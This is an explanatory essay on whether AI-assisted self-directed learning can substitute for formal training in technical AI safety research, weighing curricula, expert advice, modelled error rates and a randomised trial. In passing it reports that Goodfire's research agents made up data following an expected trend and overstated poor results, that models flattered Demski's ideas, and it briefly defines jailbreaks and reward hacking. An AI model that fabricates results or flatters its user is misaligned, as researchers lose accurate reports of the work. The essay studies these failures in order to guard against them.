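# Can fast self-directed learning with AI assistance replace formal technical training in AI safety research?

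## What safety research requires and how people have learned it

Technical AI safety research uses experiments, software and mathematics to keep AI systems from behaving in ways their makers did not intend. Researchers generally work at AI companies, universities or independent non-profits. They have usually entered the field through formal technical training, which means a degree, a doctorate or a supervised engineering job that teaches a technical field over years.

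In self-directed learning, the learner chooses the material, order and pace, without taking a course that leads to a credential. Newcomers to AI safety have always done some of this. They can now do it with AI assistance, which means using a language model to explain, write, run or check technical work. A language model is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that has learned from a very large body of text to write text and code. Some people in the field think a capable newcomer can use this assistance to learn the coding and domain knowledge for an unfamiliar research area in weeks. Others think that specialised engineering and checking AI-written code still require years of background. They disagree partly because the work itself varies.

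### Four kinds of work

In an early experiment on model behaviour, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. A good backflip is hard to define with a formula, so they had people watch pairs of short video clips and pick the one that looked more like a backflip. A neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers, called weights) learned from these choices to score any movement roughly as a person would. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error to raise a score, then trained the robot on those scores. In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Leike, one of the researchers, explained how this could go wrong. When people stopped giving feedback while the robot kept learning, its movements became unlike those the scoring network had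 been trained on. The scores stopped reflecting what people wanted, and the robot learned strange movements that scored well. This kind of failure doesn't crash the program, so somebody has to watch the clips and question the scores. Leike added that results in this kind of learning can vary widely between runs that differ only in their random starting point, so an experimenter who runs the code only once can easily mistake luck for progress.

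Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a neural network's internal workings to learn how it computes its outputs. *AI safety technical research*, the current guide to the field from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, gives as one example a study of how DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero learns chess. In this sort of work, a researcher feeds the network many thousands of positions, records the numbers inside it at each layer, and tests whether a simple formula can recover from them a concept that a human player would recognise, such as which side has more pieces. Repeating this with copies of the network from different stages of training shows roughly when the concept appears. The code for this is short, but interpreting the results is harder, because a formula can recover a concept from numbers that have no influence on the program's moves. To find out whether the numbers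 have any influence, the researcher needs further experiments in which she alters them and looks for a change in play.

*How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (Rogers-Smith, 2022) gives an example of large-scale engineering: building software for networks too big to fit on one GPU, the kind of chip that trains them. A network with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills 2,000 gigabytes, many times the memory of a single chip. The engineer has to divide the network among many chips, pass intermediate results between them in the right order, and at each training step combine the corrections that the chips compute separately. If the code combines them wrongly, training may still run and the network may still improve, but less than it should. A mistake like this, which lets the code run but produces a plausible, wrong result, is called a silent error. Like computer security and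 chip design, this work is specialised engineering, which depends on deep knowledge of one technical system.

Mathematical theory is quite different. One of 80,000 Hours' examples is *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, by Christiano, Neyman and Xu, which is about working mathematicians' habit of assuming things are unrelated until they find a link. For example, if one event has a probability of one half and another has a probability of one third, they will guess one sixth for both together and revise the guess if a link turns up. The task is to turn this habit into a general procedure that estimates formal quantities, takes in new arguments and stays self-consistent. The hope is that such a procedure could estimate how often a network will do something rare and harmful before anyone has seen it happen.

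### What a lead, an engineer and a theorist need to know

These tasks fall to people with different strengths. Rogers-Smith separates research leads, who add value mainly by choosing and directing good projects, from research contributors, who add it by carrying projects out quickly. Most contributors to experimental work are engineers. His scheme, which he took largely from Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, grades each role by the skills it needs. In the table, "research taste" means the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing, and "alignment" means the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims people intend for it.

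| | Research lead (experimental) | Research engineer | Theorist (lead) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming and machine learning engineering | Moderate | Strong programming; most jobs also need strong machine learning engineering | Perhaps a little programming |
| Research taste | Strong | Moderate | Extremely strong |
| Knowledge of alignment | Strong | Moderate | Strong |
| Doctorate | Not strictly required, but most have one | Not required | Not required, but helpful |

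Theorists need the most taste because they get little feedback on their ideas compared with the other roles. An experimenter with a bad idea usually finds out when the experiment fails, whereas a theorist can spend a year on a framework that has no bearing on real systems. The other two roles overlap more than the table suggests. According to *So you want to work on technical AI safety*, by a research lead at Timaeus, a small organisation, leads still have to execute, contributors still have to decide what to try next, and at small organisations one person often fills both roles.

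80,000 Hours has collected rougher tests of readiness from employers. DeepMind's safety team said it would probably want to interview an aspiring research engineer who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic wanted to see anyone who could, in a few weeks, add a complex feature to a major machine learning library or fix a very serious bug in one. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does theoretical research, was open to people with no research background and looked for creativity, experience with algorithms or proofs, broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science, and extensive thought about alignment. DeepMind's test dates from 2022 or earlier, before coding agents (AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps with little human input) were widely used. An applicant who has an agent reproduce the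 paper may finish much sooner, but the result is weaker evidence of what she can do herself.

### How the advice on entry changed

After first asking leaders of the field how to enter it, 80,000 Hours wrote in *How to pursue a career in research to lower the risks* (2015) that a doctorate was "a natural next step, but can sometimes be skipped". It judged a person's fit for technical work by whether they had done, or could realistically do well in, a top-20 master's or doctoral programme in computer science or mathematics.

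Leike's advice in March 2018 was stricter. He recommended taking a degree in computer science and mathematics, choosing the harder courses, publishing at least one paper, and then finding a doctoral supervisor with plenty of time. His reason was a shortage of people, and he told Wiblin and Harris that DeepMind's safety team would have liked to hire more researchers with a machine learning doctorate "or equivalent experience". He also said that an undergraduate degree selects for people who quickly understand what is already known, while research requires being comfortable with what nobody understands yet.

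Wiblin and Harris (2018) described a faster route in *PhD or programming?*, an interview with Daniel Ziegler, who had left a machine learning doctorate at Stanford to become an engineer at OpenAI. 80,000 Hours compared the roughly six weeks he spent preparing for his OpenAI interview with the six years the doctorate might have taken, and reported his view that many others could do the same. The comparison makes six weeks of preparation look more effective than it was, because Ziegler already had whatever ability or training had got him into Stanford.

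A PhD was still the standard recommendation. Todd (2021), a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, wrote in its *AI Safety researcher career review* that the first step was "usually to pursue a PhD in machine learning at a good school". Research posts at DeepMind and in universities made up a large share of the best positions and were likely to require one. Engineers did not need a PhD and could instead take a master's degree or train in industry.

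For Rogers-Smith, whether a reader needed a doctorate depended on whether they wanted to be a lead or a contributor. Most leads had one, he thought, because doctorates teach research skills that are hard to learn elsewhere and, above all, because they are the most common way to get a great researcher as a mentor. Yet in April 2022 he could name ten people without doctorates who were doing the work of a lead and clearly deserved funding, though he suspected that several of them would do much better work in five years' time if they got one. He considered academia a poor place for engineers to learn, since few colleagues there are excellent programmers. He also passed on a view from Anthropic that the slow, hard part of the training is long practice at writing code: "ML is the easy bit, we can teach that." Coding agents are now meant to do the work that, on this view, takes longest to learn.

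By 2023 Leike had changed his mind. 80,000 Hours introduced a second interview with him by noting that he was now head of alignment at OpenAI, and a reader's comment under Todd's review quotes him as saying of the machine learning doctorate, "I don't think you need that at all." He also doubted that anyone starting a doctorate then would have much time left to use it. His advice therefore depended a good deal on his forecast of AI progress, and it is weak evidence that the skills had become quicker to learn.

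Short courses and fellowships developed to fill the gap. In a fellowship, newcomers do safety research under a mentor for some months. Redwood Research, a non-profit, ran a machine learning bootcamp for aspiring alignment engineers, and ARENA, a course in alignment engineering, followed. By 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Want to upskill in technical AI safety?* listed 67 resources, including ten programmes with mentorship or other structured support and Neel Nanda's guide to becoming a mechanistic interpretability researcher.

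Learners first used language models as tutors that could explain a paper or find a bug on request, and later as coding agents. In a May 2026 interview, Todd, a career adviser, called AI very good at software tasks that take several hours. According to Qureshi, who interviewed him, Todd also argued that engineers who review AI-written code are busier and more valuable than ever. This is his judgement and is not backed by figures. If he is right, employers need people who can tell good code from bad, a skill people used to learn through long practice at writing code.

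80,000 Hours now gives less strict advice than Todd did in 2021, but it is more cautious than claims that people can learn the skills in weeks. It says that some technical roles require a doctorate but many do not. A strong software engineer can apply for experimental work immediately, even without a background in machine learning. Exceptionally talented people have moved over from other quantitative fields in less than a year, but others may need several years to build up their skills. The vast majority of research leads still have doctorates, and the best way to learn experimental research is to work somewhere that does it well. Independent study suits some people, but many find it fairly tough because it lacks structure and mentorship. A language model can supply a good deal of structure on request, but it is much less clear whether it can replace a mentor's judgement about which project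 to drop.

In the same interview, which 80,000 Hours published, Todd estimated that people can move into the field within a few months. In his plan, they take a crash course in the main problems, talk to people at organisations they might join, apply widely to jobs and fellowships, and build a project to show employers. The plan and the estimate apply to lawyers, communicators and operations staff as much as to researchers. Todd warned that many of the jobs have a lot of applicants per place, and he advised those who get no offer to spend a year or two learning a useful skill elsewhere. He called taking an offer the quickest way to get further up to speed, so some of the learning comes after the move.

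### What "substitute" can mean

Suppose a biologist who has never studied machine learning asks a coding agent to repeat the AlphaZero study on a new chess network. Three days later, she has a chart showing when each concept appears. Has AI assistance substituted for training?

If the question is whether a newcomer can produce a sound result with AI, then AI-assisted learning has replaced formal training in the biologist's case, provided her chart is right. The field has learned something new, however little she understood of the work. But someone has to verify the chart, which means checking that the code does what it is claimed to do and that the result is correct. If an experienced colleague does this, the biologist's own ignorance may matter little. But if no one else will look at the code, the result is only as reliable as her own ability to check it, and she may not have that skill.

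The separate claim that the biologist acquired the skill would be true if, after some weeks of this, she could design the next study herself, or could explain why a formula might recover a concept that plays no part in the network's moves. Whether she could do so depends largely on how she used the AI. The chart could look the same whether she asked the AI to explain each step or practised delegation, which means having the AI do the task instead of using it to understand the task.

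A further claim is that an organisation would hire her and trust her to run experiments that others will build on. Employers cannot see skill directly, so they rely on publications, references, past jobs and work tests. A person with the skill can be turned down because she has no record, and someone can be hired because of a project that an agent mostly did. Success in one of these senses is therefore weak evidence for the others.

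Lacking credentials is also different from lacking background. Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, has no undergraduate degree. According to Todd, Olah worked on machine learning on his own and eventually got an internship at Google Brain. Similarly, a programmer who has taught herself for ten years can have much more background than a new graduate who has never worked on a large codebase. Careers like Olah's are good evidence that employers will overlook a missing degree, but they have little bearing on whether someone can learn in six weeks what he learned over years.

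### Terms for reading the evidence

Assisted performance is how well a person does a task with AI available. For example, a biologist might finish a chart in three days with help from an AI agent. An unaided test measures what a person can do or explain without AI. A week later, an examiner might plant a bug in the biologist's code and ask her to find it using only a printout. Someone can perform well with AI and still score poorly without it, so a trial that measures only one of these can't establish the other.

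Effect size (*d*) is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out individual scores are. If learners with an AI tutor average 75 on an exam, learners without one average 70, and the standard deviation is 10, then *d* is 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average learner in the higher group does better than about 69 per cent of the lower group. Dividing by the standard deviation lets a reader compare trials that used different exams, but an exam in basic programming is still unlike research.

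A selection effect is a difference in outcomes caused by who was admitted or chose to take part, rather than by the training. If a fellowship admits one applicant in twenty and most of its fellows later find safety jobs, some of them would have found those jobs anyway. Trials assign people to groups at random, which makes talent and motivation about equal across the groups, but success stories and lists of alumni don't control for these differences.

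## The arguments for quick learning and for prior background

Neither side thinks a newcomer can learn everything an experienced engineer knows in six weeks. Supporters of quick learning think she can do useful safety research without most of that knowledge, because AI can supply what she lacks when she needs it. Those who insist on prior background doubt that she will notice when her work depends on something she doesn't know.

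### Why a few weeks might be enough

The first argument for quick learning is that much AI safety work requires little theory. In a post for software engineers, BlueDot, an organisation that runs AI safety courses, says that an engineer with a basic understanding of how AI systems work could test whether a safety technique that works on GPT-4 also works on Claude. She could also try a published defence against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) on new prompts or larger models, or repeat an experiment with one variable changed. BlueDot considers these real contributions because they show where a result holds and where it doesn't. But it thinks that people need far more machine learning expertise to design new reinforcement learning methods for alignment, invent radically new interpretability techniques or lead a line of research. The post's examples suggest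 that people who can already program can do such experiments without much machine learning theory, but they are little evidence about people who can't program.

A newcomer also no longer has to learn a subject in textbook order, because she can ask a language model for the one piece she lacks when she needs it. *You and Your Research Agent*, an account by the interpretability company Goodfire of several months' work with agents, gives an example from Evo 2, a network trained on DNA. Evo 2 behaves differently on the sequences TAA, TAG and TGA. A machine learning specialist might see nothing special in them, but an agent can immediately identify them as the three stop codons, which mark where a protein ends. An agent can likewise help a biologist whose training run has stalled. The Evo 2 example had a visible pattern to ask about, though, and a learner won't ask about a gap she hasn't noticed.

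Quick feedback should help too, because people learn a skill faster when they soon find out whether they did it well. Willison (2026) quotes the machine learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who says he used to check whether an idea was promising by putting together a clumsy test himself or asking a student to run something short. Now he gets that early signal from Claude Code, a coding agent, and a few days of computing. This saves him effort more than waiting time. As someone who used to hand such jobs to students, he can probably tell when an answer looks wrong. A beginner gets answers just as fast, but she learns from them only if they are right or she can see that they are wrong.

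If AI can write the code and explain the background, newcomers may do better to spend their time developing research taste by practising choosing experiments and interpreting results. Some people who favour quick learning want beginners to write a fair amount of code themselves first, while others would have them write none.

### Nanda's curriculum

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, belongs to the more demanding group. In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, Nanda (2025) advises newcomers to learn the bare minimum and then keep learning by doing research. He recommends spending at most a month on the basics, meaning a full-time month of about 200 hours, or twenty weeks at ten hours a week.

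During this time the learner writes a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, from scratch. She also learns four techniques well enough to code them on a small model, with as much help as she likes, and to explain them correctly. The first is the linear probe, the kind of simple formula used in the AlphaZero study. The second is activation patching, which means copying internal numbers from one run of the network into another to find out which of them change the answer. The third is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits those numbers into parts that are easier to interpret. The fourth is collecting the texts that a given part of the network responds to most strongly.

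One of Nanda's exercises shows how small a first experiment can be. The learner has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones. She runs GPT-2 Small, an old and simple model, on all of them and records its internal numbers at a middle layer. Then she subtracts the average for the sad prompts from the average for the happy ones to get a list of numbers, *v*, called a steering vector. While GPT-2 writes new text, she adds a multiple of *v* to its numbers at that layer, *h*, to get *h* + *av*. Another model rates how happy the text is, and the ratings should go up. Nanda warns that the result depends heavily on the multiplier *a*, so the learner has to try many values. He also warns her to leave the first token (the first word or piece of a word) of each prompt out of the averages, because the network's numbers there are often abnormally large.

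In most of Nanda's exercises for learning from a model, the learner explains and the model corrects her. She gives it a survey of the field's techniques, describes each one in her own words, and repeats this until the model finds no errors. Because models tend to flatter the user, Nanda suggests pretending that someone else wrote the description, such as a friend who wants brutally honest feedback. She can also ask for questions that lead her to an answer, or for programming exercises with blank functions to fill in and tests that check them. When she can't verify a fact herself, she asks several models and compares their answers. This catches many fabrications, though models trained on similar text can make the same mistake. While working through tutorials, she may use AI only as a tutor and may not copy its code.

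For the next two to four weeks she does throwaway projects of one to five days each. She might reproduce the main result of a paper which found that a model's refusals depend on a single direction in its internal numbers, then try the method on a newer model. If she has learned nothing in two hours, she tries another approach. Before testing a hypothesis she spends five minutes listing ways it could be false, and after each project she spends at least an hour reviewing her mistakes. At this stage Nanda wants AI to write much of the code. In September 2025 he preferred Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, to Claude Code because Cursor made the code easier to read. He called Claude Code "tempting but bad for learning and iteration".

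After that she works in sprints of one to two weeks, dropping each project at the end unless it is going very well. She also begins to practise choosing questions and writing up results for the public. A full-time learner reaches this last, open-ended stage after about six to eight weeks, so the curriculum supports the claim that people can begin research within weeks, though Nanda doesn't promise that they will be good at it by then.

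The plan assumes basic Python, introductory machine learning and access to a GPU. He wrote it for people to follow alone, but he thinks that a good mentor speeds everything up and that finding one should be a major priority. A mentor can suggest the first research question, point out flaws the learner is too involved to notice, and press her to drop a failing project. He also considers interpretability unusually easy to learn alone, because it has plenty of teaching material, needs little computing power and gives quick feedback. Someone who hopes to learn another branch of safety research this fast would have to check whether it shares these advantages.

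### Leaving all the code to AI

BlueDot's *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* advises participants in 30-hour sprints to vibe-code all of their code, which means describing a program in plain language and letting AI write it. BlueDot argues that 30 hours is too short to learn both engineering and research, so participants should choose the skill they want to train and ignore the other. BlueDot favors research taste, which grows through many rounds of choosing an experiment, guessing the outcome and being surprised.

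A coding agent could let a participant run more experiments in the same time. Suppose an experiment takes five hours to code by hand and one hour to think about, so she can finish five in 30 hours. If an agent cuts the coding to half an hour, she can finish twenty. BlueDot adds that she will have more time for writing, which is how she gets feedback and her next opportunity, and that nobody will be impressed by handwritten code. It also expects AI to remain faster at coding than any person, so directing it is a skill worth practising.

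The extra experiments only help if their results are mostly right. A participant who revises her intuitions because of a bug has learned something false, and she may carry it into the next project. BlueDot agrees that she has to be sure the code implements the experiment she intended. It recommends that she ask the model that wrote the code for a summary and question it until she is confident.

How well this works depends on what she asks. If the model misunderstood her request, its summary may rest on the same misunderstanding and still sound sensible. She learns more from questions whose answers she can check, such as asking to see ten prompts exactly as the network received them, or how many examples the program discarded and why. Beginners can ask such questions, but people who have been misled by such errors before are more likely to think of them. Nanda recommends a stronger check for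 work meant for publication. If AI wrote most of a key experiment, the researcher should write it again by hand. That takes more time than a 30-hour sprint allows, and it requires programming skill, which BlueDot tells people not to train during the sprint.

BlueDot's advice makes sense for a short exercise meant mainly to build the researcher's skills. Following it would be much riskier when other people will rely on the result.

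### Errors that look like findings

In ordinary software, a bug usually causes a crash or a broken feature. Liu argues in *The Engineering Foundations in Empirical AI Safety* that a bug in safety research can easily be mistaken for a discovery about the model. Suppose a researcher is testing a safeguard against reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. A bug keeps the reward at zero, so the model gains nothing by cheating and behaves at random. The researcher sees no cheating and concludes that her safeguard worked.

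Liu also describes a benchmark that ranked the language model DeepSeek-R1 too low because the marking script accepted "$5" and rejected "5 dollars". A safety test can fail in the same way. If its script recognises a refusal only by the word "cannot", it will mark "I will not help you" as unsafe.

Liu worries most about sociologists, biologists and policy analysts who use agents to build experiments they couldn't have programmed themselves. For instance, an agent may install the latest version of every library without recording which versions it used. When someone repeats the experiment months later, the libraries have changed and the result is different. A trained engineer records the versions out of habit, but a newcomer may not know that they matter.

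Liu gives no figures for how often newcomers make such mistakes, or for how much less often engineers do. The marking script is also a poor example of an error that only training would reveal, because anyone who read a dozen of the rejected answers would have noticed that some were correct. Nanda gives a better example. Openly available models differ in the special markers they expect around a user's message. With the wrong markers, a model may still give sensible answers that are only somewhat worse than they should be. This can corrupt an experiment, and the researcher may not notice even after reading the answers. To avoid the mistake, they have to know that the formats differ and look up the right one.

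Yet Nanda passed this on in only a couple of sentences, and the trap with the first token fits in a footnote. If most of what experienced people know is short warnings like these, a newcomer doesn't need to make every mistake herself. She can ask a model what people usually get wrong in this kind of experiment and work through the list. This is probably the best reply to the argument that newcomers need prior background, and it works as long as the model can supply the relevant warning and she can tell which ones apply to her. It works less well when what an experienced person has is a feeling that a number is too high.

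Goodfire's researchers found that their agents lacked this feeling. A software agent can run tests and correct its code until they pass, but no such tests exist for an experiment's conclusion. Goodfire's agents erred towards optimism. One that couldn't download a dataset made up data that followed the expected trend. Others presented poor results as meaningful or accepted a perfect score that was caused by a bug. Goodfire expected many of these habits to disappear as models improved, and it was writing at the time of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so current agents may well behave better. In the meantime, a newcomer who is just as optimistic is badly placed to correct the agent. One non-specialist who left an interpretability project to an agent could not vouch for any of the output.

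Researchers can check code without years of practice. Liu recommends small tests of single parts, such as checking that a model refuses a request equally often regardless of the user's name. Researchers can also fix the random seeds and run every experiment in an identical, isolated software environment. An AI agent can write the code for all of this in minutes. But a test only catches the errors its writer thought of, and if the same agent writes both the experiment and the test, one misunderstanding can cause errors in both.

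A second model offers a more independent check. Goodfire had GPT-5 read the record of an experiment by Claude Sonnet 4, and GPT-5 found an error in the code. The company also used critic agents, which review a finished experiment for flaws or interrupt an agent that is taking a shortcut. This is good evidence that one model can find another's mistakes, but Goodfire reports only examples, not a rate, so readers can't tell how many errors both models missed. Goodfire's researchers still described human checking as the main limit on how many experiments their agents could usefully run.

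Technical background doesn't guarantee good checking either. In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, Newport relays a story about a senior engineer whose AI-written features twice crashed his company's product. He had never had such quality problems before. The code had looked reasonable, and the bugs were hard to spot. This is one anecdote from commercial software, but it suggests that someone who knows enough to find an error can still miss it, especially when an agent produces more code than they have time to read.

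### What a good checker is worth

How much this matters depends on how often AI makes silent errors and how many of them a reviewer catches. The figures below are invented and only illustrate how these two quantities combine.

Suppose an experiment has ten components, such as loading the data, formatting the prompts and marking the answers, and each independently has a 3% chance of containing a silent error. The chance that all ten are sound is 0.97¹⁰, or about 0.74. That leaves about a 26% chance of at least one error, even though each component looks reliable on its own.

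A reviewer who catches 80% of errors reduces the chance of an error in each component from 3% to 0.6%, and the chance that the experiment contains an error falls to about 6%. If the reviewer catches 20%, those chances are 2.4% and about 22%. In general, if each of *n* components has an error with probability *p*, and the reviewer catches a share *c* of errors, the chance that at least one remains is 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *c*))ⁿ. The table also gives the results for a better AI that makes an error in 0.5% of components.

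| Chance of at least one silent error | No review | Reviewer catches 20% | Reviewer catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 components, 3% error rate | 26% | 22% | 6% |
| 10 components, 0.5% error rate | 5% | 4% | 1% |
| 50 components, 0.5% error rate | 22% | 18% | 5% |

With the better AI, the skilled reviewer's advantage over the unskilled one on a ten-part experiment falls from sixteen percentage points to three. An employer with a small project might reasonably not care which of them checks it. But people with better tools usually attempt bigger projects. With fifty parts, both the risk and the skilled reviewer's advantage return almost to their earlier levels. Whether better AI makes background less important therefore depends partly on whether projects grow faster than error rates fall.

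Better checking by AI would reduce errors more directly. If a second model catches 70% of the original errors and an unskilled reviewer then catches 20% of the rest, the 3% error rate leaves a 7% chance of an error in a ten-part experiment. That is about the same as for a skilled reviewer working alone. If the novice can only spot mistakes that the model has already found, her review adds nothing and the chance is about 9%. A skilled reviewer using the same model lowers it to 2%, again provided that the reviewer and the model miss different errors.

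The remaining errors also tend to attract attention. Nanda warns that exciting results are more likely than dull ones to be false. Suppose that 100 unreviewed experiments are flawed at the 26% rate, and that half of the flawed results look exciting but only a tenth of the sound ones do. Then about 13 flawed and 7 sound results look exciting, so nearly two thirds of the results that people would most want to share are wrong. A newcomer can guard against this without much technical knowledge by treating every striking result as a probable bug. Nanda tries to teach this attitude early, though people tend to find it easier to apply to others' work than to their own.

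The assumption of independence does not hold in real projects. A single misunderstanding can affect five components, and a reviewer who knows the field may notice the consequences of an error without finding the line of code that caused it. The example also ignores the time reviewers spend on false alarms. Still, the disagreement is largely about these quantities, and people could measure them by planting errors in AI-written experiments and counting how many of those errors reviewers with different training find.

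### What may still take years

Nanda's curriculum prepares people for independent research. He thinks this is often enough for academic groups, but says most industry labs require significantly stronger engineering skills. Researchers there share a large, complex codebase with hundreds of others, and he expects the skills for this to take much longer to learn. Beginners have few ways to practise these skills at home, without such a codebase or colleagues to share it with.

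Distributed training, which spreads the training of one network over many chips, raises a similar difficulty. Nanda advises beginners to avoid projects that need a lot of computing. A reader commenting on his guide agrees, because long runs limit how many experiments fit into a sprint and inexperienced people waste money on them. But the reader adds that large groups of GPUs are hard to work with, and that experience with them builds practical knowledge that industry employers want. AI can explain how such a system works, but a learner needs access to the machines to get experience with a real one that keeps failing.

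Wei, a researcher who encourages colleagues to use coding agents, thinks that people can control a large codebase without writing it. His example is Linus Torvalds, the creator of the Linux operating system kernel, who said in 2020 that he no longer wrote code. Torvalds mostly merged other people's changes and gave them directions by email. Wei argues that researchers can manage code written by agents in the same way. The example shows that reading and directing can replace writing, but Torvalds could work this way because he had written the first version of Linux himself and had nearly thirty years of experience with it by then.

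Security and chip design are even harder to learn through quick experiments. Attackers look for cases that a security engineer's tests left out, so a program that passes every test may still be unsafe. A chip designer can simulate a circuit quickly, but an error that reaches manufacture may go unnoticed for months and is expensive to correct. People in these fields have good reason to want someone experienced to approve the work, even if a newcomer and an AI agent produced most of it.

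Mathematical theory has long seemed the area where AI helps least. In *LLMs for Alignment Research*, Demski (2024) complained that models were useful for programming but gave him "garbage" when he discussed mathematical and philosophical safety work. He found this puzzling because both activities turn ordinary language into something formal. With code, he could keep pointing out problems until the program worked. In theoretical discussions, the models enthusiastically agreed with whatever he proposed and repeated his points back to him, and their attempts at structured reasoning were usually wrong.

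He was judging mainly by GPT-4 and versions of Claude before Claude 3, though he noted that Claude 3 seemed somewhat better. Models have since become far stronger at mathematics, so his complaint is now mostly outdated as a judgment of what they can do. A newcomer can get correct explanations and proofs that weren't available to her in 2024, and proof-checking software can confirm that each step of a formal proof follows.

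That software can't confirm that the definitions capture the right thing, however. If a theorist's definition of an "honest" system also covers one that misleads people by leaving things out, her proof about honest systems can be flawless and still useless for safety. She has to notice the problem without the help of an experiment. Demski also suggested in a footnote that models help beginners more than experts, and that he might be a worse programmer than he is a safety researcher. If so, his good opinion of AI-written code was partly a beginner's opinion. A newcomer to theory could be just as easily pleased with a model's philosophy.

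Research taste is slow to learn for a related reason, which is that feedback takes a long time to arrive. Nanda sorts skills by how long it takes to find out whether one used them well. It takes minutes or hours for writing and running an experiment, weeks for choosing the next experiment or abandoning a project, and months for coming up with good research ideas. Coding agents shorten the first of these a great deal but the last much less, because a researcher may only learn that her idea was poor after pursuing it for a while or when other people ignore the paper. Nanda also counts spotting subtle bugs and spotting results that only seem to support a claim among the slower skills, even though both are part of everyday experimental work.

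Nanda suggests ways to develop research taste faster. Before a meeting, the learner writes down how she expects her mentor to answer each of her questions, then compares her predictions with the answers and asks about the differences. When she reads a paper, she stops after the introduction and predicts the methods and results. These exercises let her test her judgement several times a week instead of twice a year. She could use a model in place of the mentor, but she would then learn to predict the model, which is useful only if the model's taste is good. Until her own taste improves, Nanda advises her to extend an existing paper or take a question from a mentor, both of which rely on someone else's background.

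### What each view predicts

People should perform differently on tests without AI depending on how they learned. If Nanda is right, someone who has used AI as a tutor for a month should be able to explain the main techniques unaided and code simple versions with ordinary documentation. If BlueDot is right, someone who has run many AI-coded experiments will be better at choosing the next one and interpreting a surprising result, whether or not she can code alone, so a programming test would miss most of what she gained. Those who stress background expect people who delegated the work to AI to do badly at finding a planted error, and expect even careful learners to miss unfamiliar kinds of error. Shen and Tamkin's randomised trial, in which programmers learned an unfamiliar library with or without AI and then took a quiz, provides evidence on some of these predictions.

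Both views predict that a newcomer with AI will do well on short, well-defined tasks whose results are easy to check, and both are consistent with beginners gaining more than experts on routine work, as Demski supposed. They differ on longer projects that nobody else reviews. On the quick-learning view, the gap between newcomers and experienced researchers should be small when both have AI, and should shrink with each generation of models, much as Nanda thinks better tools have already helped his fellows. On the prior-background view, experienced people keep their lead when everyone has the same tools, and the lead grows with the size of the project. To distinguish the two views, an experiment would have to count silent errors, not just score whether the code ran or how quickly people finished.

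If the quick-learning view is right, people will move into research jobs after some months of study, first in young branches of the field. Nanda, who has only an undergraduate degree, told 80,000 Hours that someone who joins a small, fast-growing field can become one of its most experienced people extremely fast. He attributed his own success mostly to luck and good timing, so his career is weak evidence of what newcomers can expect in a more crowded field. If background matters as much as the other side believes, newcomers will get fellowships and write their first papers, but many will then fail to get engineering jobs at large laboratories or will wait years before they lead projects.

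Hiring records alone can't show whether quick learning can replace formal training, because employers may ask for doctorates out of habit, and selection effects may explain the success of the newcomers they do hire. A more informative test would be whether, after a year in the job, quick learners change shared code without close supervision and whether other people can reproduce their results as often as those of colleagues with longer training.

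## Trials in which programmers used AI and were then tested without it

Newcomers to a research area often have to use a software library before they understand it. Shen and Tamkin (2026) measured how much programmers learn about a library when they first use it, with and without AI, in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. Their trial came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme.

### Fifty-two programmers and an unfamiliar library

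The 52 participants had all used Python for more than a year, wrote it at least once a week and had tried AI coding help. None had used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming. An asynchronous program can work on one task while it waits for another to finish. Safety researchers often write such programs because they can send a thousand prompts to a language model without waiting for each answer before sending the next prompt.

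After a short warm-up without AI, participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. The first was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran. The second was to write a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions and web search, and a randomly chosen half (26 people) also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete, correct solution on request. Shen and Tamkin asked everyone to work as fast as possible. Both groups then took a 14-question, 27-point quiz without AI. They had to find bugs, read code and answer questions about concepts, such as what happens to a parent task when a child task fails with an unhandled error. They didn't have to write code.

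The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average (*d* = 0.738, *p* = 0.010). If AI made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance in about one in a hundred such trials. Shen and Tamkin call the gap 17%, but 4.15 out of 27 is 15.4%. Anthropic's summary gives averages of 50% with AI and 67% without, while its chart shows about 65% for the latter, which fits the points better. A gap of about 15 percentage points is therefore the safer figure, and it means the AI group scored nearly a quarter lower than the control group.

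The AI group took about 23 minutes and the control group about 25, which was not a significant difference (*p* = 0.391). But four of the 26 people in the control group ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished, so the measured difference probably understates AI's advantage. In a pilot with 20 people, the AI group was much faster (*d* = 1.11), and recordings showed several people without AI struggling with ordinary Python, such as formatting text. Shen and Tamkin then added hints about these Python problems to the main trial. The hints made it a fairer test of learning Trio, but a biologist with weak Python would lose time on such problems, so AI would probably save her more time than the trial suggests.

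Of the 52 participants, 29 had been coding for seven years or more and only four for three years or less, although Anthropic calls them "mostly junior". About three quarters had used asyncio, Python's standard library for the same kind of programming. They were more like engineers moving into safety research than people who have never programmed. The control group had the higher average at every level of experience, but four people are too few to say much about beginners.

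In two early pilots, Shen and Tamkin found that between a quarter and a third of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, so they changed recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings. The groups still differed slightly, by chance, in what they knew beforehand. On a five-question test of asynchronous programming before the trial, six people in the control group got full marks, compared with three in the AI group. Adjusting for speed on the warm-up hardly changed the result (*d* = 0.725), but this doesn't correct for prior knowledge of the subject.

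### How large an effect the trial could detect

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. With two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is

*n* ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 16 / *d*².

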